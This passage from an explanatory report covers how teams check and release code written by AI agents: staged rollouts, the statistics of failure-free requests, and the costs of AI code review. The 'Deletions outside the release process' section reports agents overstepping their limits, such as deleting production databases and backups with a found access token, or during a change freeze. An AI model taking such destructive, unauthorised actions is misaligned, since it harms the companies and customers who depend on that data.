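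The audit is a useful example but very limited evidence about deployment. It covers 50 records from three days in July 2026. Five pull requests reached the point where a test release was possible; three went ahead and two stopped. People kept control of every production release, so the study doesn't show how the agents' changes performed for customers. Everyone who wrote the study works for MewDesign, and it had no comparison group. The system leaves a short gap between checking an approval and acting on it, during which the code could change. Because the automation writes through a person's GitHub account, the account name alone can't show whether the person or the automation wrote an approval.

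### Releasing in stages

A staged release exposes a new version to real conditions gradually, so that a fault affects few people before someone notices it. For the shop's refund code, it could work like this:

1. **Test environment.** The team installs the exact package on a copy of the production system with artificial data. This shows whether the program starts, connects to its database and completes a refund.
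2. **Shadow traffic.** The system copies real requests to the new version, but customers still receive the old version's answers. The team compares the two, as in a differential test. The new version must not pay real refunds, so the team connects it to a stand-in for the payment provider, which leaves the real connection untested.
3. **A small share of users.** The new version now serves 5% of customers. The team compares their failure rate with that of customers on the old version during the same hours, so that an outage at the payment provider doesn't count against the new code.
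4. **Wider release.** The share rises to 25% and then 100%. Some faults appear only under heavier use, such as two employees refunding the same order at once.
5. **Automatic rollback.** If failures exceed a limit set in advance at any point after step 2, the system sends all customers back to the old version.

Rollback works only if the old version can read the data the new one has written, and it can't recover money the shop has already paid out.

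Release and production use show how software behaves under load, which is hard to predict from a test environment. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) makes this point about software that itself contains AI agents. The performance of such software is difficult to evaluate without realistic workloads, and only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover performance, security, resilience and similar requirements.

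### What 3,000 successful requests show

Suppose the new version handles n requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, each request would succeed with probability 0.999, and the chance that all n succeed would be 0.999^n. The team wants that chance to be at most 5%:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

So 2,995 requests, or about 3,000, are enough. A version with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to handle them all without a failure. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, because ln(0.05) is close to −3.

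If the shop receives 60,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles 3,000 a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free requests needed | Time at 3,000 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | About 2.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 day |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 days |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | About 3 million | 2.7 years |

"95% confidence" means that a version with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this version has a 95% chance of being good enough, which would also depend on how reliable the agent's work usually is. At a failure rate just under 0.1%, almost 60 requests a day would still fail once all customers have the new version.

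The team also has to choose the number of requests in advance. If it restarts the count after every failure without changing the code, even a bad version will eventually handle 3,000 in a row without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 requests for the same confidence.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the traffic is representative. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a partial refund, and half of all partial refunds fail. Those failures are 0.05% of all requests, so the version can meet the 0.1% target even though the new feature is badly broken. To show that partial refunds fail less than 0.1% of the time, the team needs about 3,000 successful partial refunds, which would take about three million requests.

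Real traffic can also fail to trigger a fault for months. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) recounts Microsoft's explanation of an outage on 13 November 2026. In July, the company had released a fix for the servers in front of Microsoft 365, its online office software. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it had been live worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but the same kind of bug in an agent's code could go undetected in a staged release.

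Failures must also be independent. If the 3,000 requests come from 30 customers and the fault depends on a customer's currency, the team has in effect made 30 observations and can conclude only that the fault affects fewer than about 10% of customers.

Finally, production use adds evidence only if failures are detected. A monitor that counts crashes will miss a refund of the wrong amount. If a monitor detects one failure in ten, the team needs about 30,000 requests without a detected failure, and if it detects none, no amount of traffic is enough. Comparing each order's refunds with its payment every night would catch overpayments that don't cause a crash.

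Each new release also restarts the count of requests, because the earlier requests ran on different code. If agents release three versions a day, no version will handle 3,000 requests at the 5% stage.

This method suits failures that the shop can tolerate and repair. Suppose one request in 100,000 permanently erases a customer's order history. A trial of 3,000 requests would have a 97% chance of missing the fault, but after the full release, the shop would lose about four histories a week. Rollback would prevent further losses but wouldn't restore the erased histories. For that kind of harm, the team needs evidence from before the release, such as proof that the program has no permission to delete histories and a recent test showing that the backups work.

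### Deletions outside the release process

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that a single request deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

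In the hosting company Railway's own account, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's API. The API deleted data immediately, with no way to undo it, while the website gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to all deletions.

The missing evidence was an approval for deleting this particular database. The token showed only that the caller had access. If Railway had required the kind of separate approval Koch describes at the moment of deletion, it could have refused the request. The 48-hour window would have made the mistake much easier to reverse, though it would not have stopped the agent.

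Companies sometimes dispute whether an agent caused an incident. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to that report, engineers let the Kiro coding tool make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the event affected one cost-management service in one of its 39 regions.

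The two explanations are compatible, since an agent can do more damage if its access is too broad. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reports that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. That approval is the missing evidence. Requiring it would probably have stopped the change, whether a person or an agent proposed it, if the reviewer had seen that it included deleting the environment.

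A rule against changes does not prevent them if the agent still has the access to make them. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. A gate that blocked any change without a recorded exception to the freeze would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent could not create the exception itself.

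### How often do AI-written changes fail after release?

These incidents can't provide a failure rate, because nobody counts the agent actions that cause no trouble. The closest available figure comes from a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026, reported in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Of those surveyed, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also said 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

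The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools, and it relies on the leaders' own judgement of what caused each incident. Even if the 81% is accurate, it is a share of companies, not of changes. Suppose every company released the same number of AI-written changes, each with the same independent chance of causing an incident:

| AI-written changes per company in six months | Chance per change that would give 81% |
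| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.017% |

The same survey result is therefore consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of 100. It also lacks a comparison with outages caused by human-written changes.

A company could measure the rate from its own records by marking which released changes an agent wrote and which led to a rollback, an urgent fix or an incident. It would then need to compare agent and human changes of similar size and risk, because teams may give agents the easier work. At a failure rate of 0.17%, 1,000 changes would produce only one or two failures, so most companies would need years of records or data pooled with other companies.

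## How much checking is worth its cost and delay?

A check is worth adding if the loss it prevents outweighs the model fee, the computing time, the delay, the demand on people's attention and the good work it wrongly rejects. Recent AI reviews cost from under a cent to about $25 each. In an invented example below, reviewing the riskiest fifth of changes costs about $97 per fault caught, compared with about $596 for the rest.

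### What a check costs

In *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare gives figures for 131,246 AI reviews of its own code between 10 March and 9 April 2026. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a product the company sells. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran 810 reviews as an experiment. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness with a built-in AI reviewer.

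| Cost | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model calls, per review | $0.002 to $0.12 on average, depending on the model and its settings | Shen and colleagues |
| | $1.19 on average, and at most $4.45 for 99% of reviews | Cloudflare |
| | $15 to $25 on average | Anthropic (vendor) |
| Waiting for an AI review | Median under one minute | Shen and colleagues |
| | Median 3 minutes 39 seconds | Cloudflare |
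| | 20 minutes on average | Anthropic (vendor) |
| Waiting for a first human review | Often hours | Cloudflare |
| Good work refused | 6% to 20% of correct patches | Shen and colleagues |

These prices cover different systems and different code. Nobody has compared the three on the same changes, so it is unclear whether a $20 review finds more than a $1 review. Cloudflare's figure also counts one of its models as free because the company runs that model on its own service.

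A change usually needs more than one review. Cloudflare's system reviewed changes again when engineers pushed fixes, averaging 2.7 reviews and about $3.25 per change. With the same average number of reviews, Anthropic's product would cost roughly $40 to $68 per change if it ran after every push. Anthropic also lets teams run it once per pull request or only on request.

Computing time varies too much for a typical figure to be useful. Jarmak describes large organisations whose builds and tests are too slow to run in full on every change. AI review also uses computing time, and since 1 June 2026 GitHub has charged for both tokens and computing minutes in Copilot's code review, according to *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request*, a blog post by the vendor Codacy. Time can also run out, as in the LoopSkill trial, which gave every task a fixed 30 minutes.

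*The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a figure of 10–15% of working hours spent on human review at large organisations, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week. The paper argues that agents should replace human reviewers, and a high figure helps that argument.

It is harder to count how often a reviewer rejects good work. Cloudflare's engineers overrode the reviewer on only 0.6% of changes, but that figure leaves out any engineers who rewrote sound code to satisfy the reviewer. The system is also biased towards approval, so a single warning doesn't normally block a change. Each rejection leads to more work, such as the extra conversation after every failure message in BOBA-Bench.

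### When another check pays for itself

Let p be the probability that a change is faulty. Checking it is worthwhile if

p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × f × h

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents, where c is the share of faulty changes it catches and L is the saving from catching a fault now instead of after release. The right side is the full cost of the check, where r is the cost per change, including computing, attention and delay, f is the share of good changes the check rejects, and h is the cost of resolving each wrong rejection.

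Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. Tests catch 60 of the faults and wrongly reject 18 good changes, which leaves 922 changes, 40 of them faulty. The team could pay $5 per change for a review that catches half of the remaining faults and wrongly rejects 5% of good changes. Each wrong rejection costs $30. The team can also rank the changes by risk, and the riskiest fifth contains 60% of the faults.

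| | All changes | Riskiest fifth | The rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes reviewed | 922 | 184 | 738 |
| Faulty changes among them | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Price of the reviews | $4,610 | $922 | $3,688 |
| Cost of good changes refused | $1,323 | $241 | $1,082 |
| Faults caught | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Cost per fault caught | $297 | $97 | $596 |

If a missed fault costs $400, the team saves $3,637 by reviewing only the riskiest fifth of its 922 changes, but only $2,067 by reviewing them all. Reviewing the rest catches eight more faults at $596 each, more than the $400 each would cost if missed, even though the average across all catches is $297. If a missed fault costs $1,000, the team should review every change.

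Applying the formula to a single change leads to the same conclusion. With L at $400, review is worth its cost if the chance of a fault exceeds about 3.2%. That chance averages 13% for the riskiest fifth of changes and about 2.2% for the rest.

Few teams know L precisely, but they may know whether a missed fault would cost more than $596. A refund that pays out twice probably would, unlike a badly aligned button. The ranking also has to be good. If it were no better than chance, the "riskiest" fifth would contain a fifth of the faults, and each catch would cost $297 again.

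Only faults that the earlier checks miss should count toward the review's value. If the same review ran before the tests, it would catch 50 faults at $127 each, which would seem cheap, but the tests would have caught many of them for less.

### Paying for a more careful review

The invented catch rate is close to a measured one. Shen and colleagues used 90 AI-written patches for Django that had passed their SWE-bench Verified tests. Stronger tests and a manual recheck classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The table shows results for the strongest model and the cheapest one.

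| Model and effort | Average price | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches refused, of 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, low | $0.044 | 37 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | $0.095 | 26 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5, high | $0.120 | 25 | 2 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | $0.002 | 43 | 2 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | $0.004 | 35 | 7 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | $0.008 | 28 | 4 |

For Opus, raising effort from low to medium cost $0.41 for each extra wrong patch caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30. Most patches in this sample were wrong, though. In the example above, where about one change in 23 is faulty, the same steps would cost about $5.80 and $32 per extra faulty change caught. Both amounts are still small compared with the cost of most bugs.

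The fee alone can be misleading. Moving Haiku from low to medium added less than two cents in fees per extra fault caught, but Haiku also refused five more correct patches. In the example, that would mean refusing 126 more good changes at $30 each, or about $650 for each extra fault caught. This estimate rests on only five patches, and the count treats answers in the wrong format as refusals. Even for Opus, two refusals out of 35 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

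The benefit of extra effort is uncertain too. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Without those patches, high effort was no longer clearly better than low effort for any of the models.

### Cheap checks first

Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can detect each kind of fault. If a type checker can find a mistake in seconds, no reviewer should have to look for it.

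The order of the checks also affects the total cost, because a change that fails the first check never reaches the second. If two checks stop changes independently, it is cheaper to start with the one that costs less per change stopped. Suppose the tests in the example cost $0.50 per change. They stop 7.8% of the 1,000 changes, so they cost $6.41 per change stopped. The review would stop 9.5% of the 1,000, counting wrong refusals, at a cost of $52.63 per change stopped. Running the tests first costs $5,110 in total, about $340 less than the reverse order.

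Checking documents before any code exists can use even fewer tokens. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, the reviewing agent used about 62,000 tokens for each blocking problem it reported in a specification and about 426,000 for each one it reported in a plan. The reported problems were not confirmed.

Repeated checks deserve the same scrutiny. In three of Abdo and Brom's projects, the reviewer used 49.8% of its tokens re-reviewing documents in which the previous review had found no blocking problems. Six of these 30 repeat reviews reported a blocking problem in the revised document, so the effort was not entirely wasted. But 29 of the 30 came from one project, whose orchestrator kept calling the reviewer without being asked to.

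A system can rerun only the tests that a change affects, as Assay does with its import-based hashes. Cloudflare gives its reviewer its own earlier findings and the developer's replies, so the reviewer doesn't start from scratch after each push.

The cost of checking also depends on the code being checked. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) reports on a fixed set of agents that reviewed and fixed 465 pull requests from 246 repositories, using three different models. CodeHealth scores code from 1 to 10 for how easy it is to maintain. Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, so a typical healthy pull request used about 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one of the same size. The association disappeared once the team adjusted for file size, so splitting up large files may matter more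 than raising the score. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which produces the score.

### Checks scaled to risk

Cloudflare sorts changes into three tiers before review:

| Tier | Rule | Agents | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | Up to 10 changed lines | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 changed lines | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any security-sensitive file | 7 or more | $1.68 |

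A change to more than 20 files also gets a full review, even if it contains few lines. Cloudflare would have paid about 41% more if every review had cost as much as the average full review. The actual saving is probably smaller, because short changes would cost less than that average even if all seven agents reviewed them.

Line count is a rough measure of risk. In an example from Anthropic, a one-line change would have broken a login system. Cloudflare's rule might still catch that case, since any file in an authentication folder gets a full review, but a short change to a payment calculation might be reviewed by only two agents. The tiers clearly save money, but Cloudflare does not report how many faults got through in each one, so it is unclear whether they match the risk.

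A team can test its own risk tiers by giving a random sample of low-risk changes the full review. Gathering enough evidence takes time because the review finds few faults in these changes. In the invented example, 100 low-risk changes contain about two faults, and the review catches one of them.

### Running checks in parallel

When checks run at the same time, people wait only for the slowest one. If tests take ten minutes and a review takes four, running both at once saves four minutes on each of the 922 changes that pass the tests, or about 61 hours. The team also pays $390 to review the 78 changes that the tests reject. That is about $6 for each hour of waiting saved, which is worthwhile if someone is waiting for the result.

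Cloudflare runs up to seven reviewing agents at once. They all read one shared file of background information, because giving each agent its own copy would multiply the cost of that information by seven.

Dhruv and colleagues found the same problem when agents write code in parallel. They ran their Fortran translation task 14 times from the same starting point, comparing the loop of one author and one reviewer with a multi-agent workflow. In that workflow, many agents translated files at the same time and one combined and tested the results. These are the runs that used only Claude Opus 5.

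| Setup | Files finished | Cost per file | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent workflow in Claude Code | 15 | $2.91 | 69 |
| Two-agent loop in Claude Code | 15 | $1.18 | 69 |
| The same loop without notes from earlier runs | 13 | $1.88 | 82 |
| Two-agent loop in the team's own harness, three runs | 12 to 15 | $0.95 to $1.07 | 38 to 43 |

In the last row, the loop finished about as many files as the multi-agent workflow at about a third of the cost per file, but the two setups also used different harnesses. The first two rows better isolate the effect of the number of agents, and in those the loop cost about 40% as much. Both of those runs could use notes from an earlier run about which files to skip. Without the notes, the loop's cost rose to about 65% of the multi-agent run's.

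Each file was short compared with the background material an agent had to read before translating it. With many agents, the workflow repeated that reading many times, and everything still had to pass through a single agent at the end. Work that needs little shared background might give the opposite result.

A cheaper model did not save money either. In the team's harness, Claude Sonnet 5 finished only three files per run, at about $2 each, because it needed several times as many tool calls per file as Opus 5. The team was testing its own tool on one task, and most comparisons are based on one to three runs.

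### Asking people only what needs judgement

Human attention is often the scarcest resource, so it helps to stop asking people questions that a search could answer. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes how Salesforce made this change while building a tool for designing mobile apps. In the first version of its workflow, agents sent nearly every open question to an engineer, including whether a component existed and which command ran the tests.

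The team then separated lookups from judgements. The agent must answer a lookup by finding and citing evidence in the code, documentation, tests or history. A person makes the judgements, because they depend on what people want.

On one feature, the team had to answer only one question, which was whether a field should lose its whole value or keep any fixed text when a user disconnects it from its data source. The team chose to clear everything. This contradicted an assumption in the draft specification, so the workflow updated the acceptance criteria and tests before coding continued. A second piece of work needed no human answers.

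This is a company's own account of two pieces of work, with no comparison and no count of later defects. Few interruptions could mean that the agents found good answers, or that they guessed at questions that needed judgement as if the answers could be looked up. Pandey's article opens with an agent that quietly misread an ambiguous requirement, and a low number of interruptions would not reveal that mistake. A team could look for such mistakes by having a person read a sample of the questions that agents answered themselves.

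### Is checking keeping pace?

Most engineers who answer surveys say that keeping up with code review isn't easy. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

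InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes for Undo, apparently the same survey of 300 leaders that Stokel-Walker covered. It identifies debugging, understanding and maintaining code as the bottleneck. Pogorelec's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (2026) covers a report by LocalStack, which sells tools for testing cloud software. The report found that testing AI-written code adds to developers' workload.

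Each of these surveys found the problem in the area where its sponsor sells a product. The sponsors may have chosen their questions accordingly, so the surveys are weak evidence about which kind of checking is furthest behind.

Measurements of actual work also show that human reviewers have more to do when teams use AI. Shen and colleagues cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review there, but the load on each remaining human reviewer still roughly doubled.

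The volume of pull requests can make full human review impractical. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) reports in a post promoting its conference that Datadog, a monitoring company, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 42 full-time reviewers. AI review of the same volume would cost about $32,500 a week at Cloudflare's cost per change.

That comparison leaves out what people learn by reading code. In the LeadDev survey, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. AAIF describes the same worry at A Place for Mom, where a team merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months with the help of a ten-stage AI review. The company's principal engineer says that an engineer can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand it well enough to fix it at 2 a.m. If faults take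 longer to repair without human review, the team should include that extra time when deciding whether to drop it.
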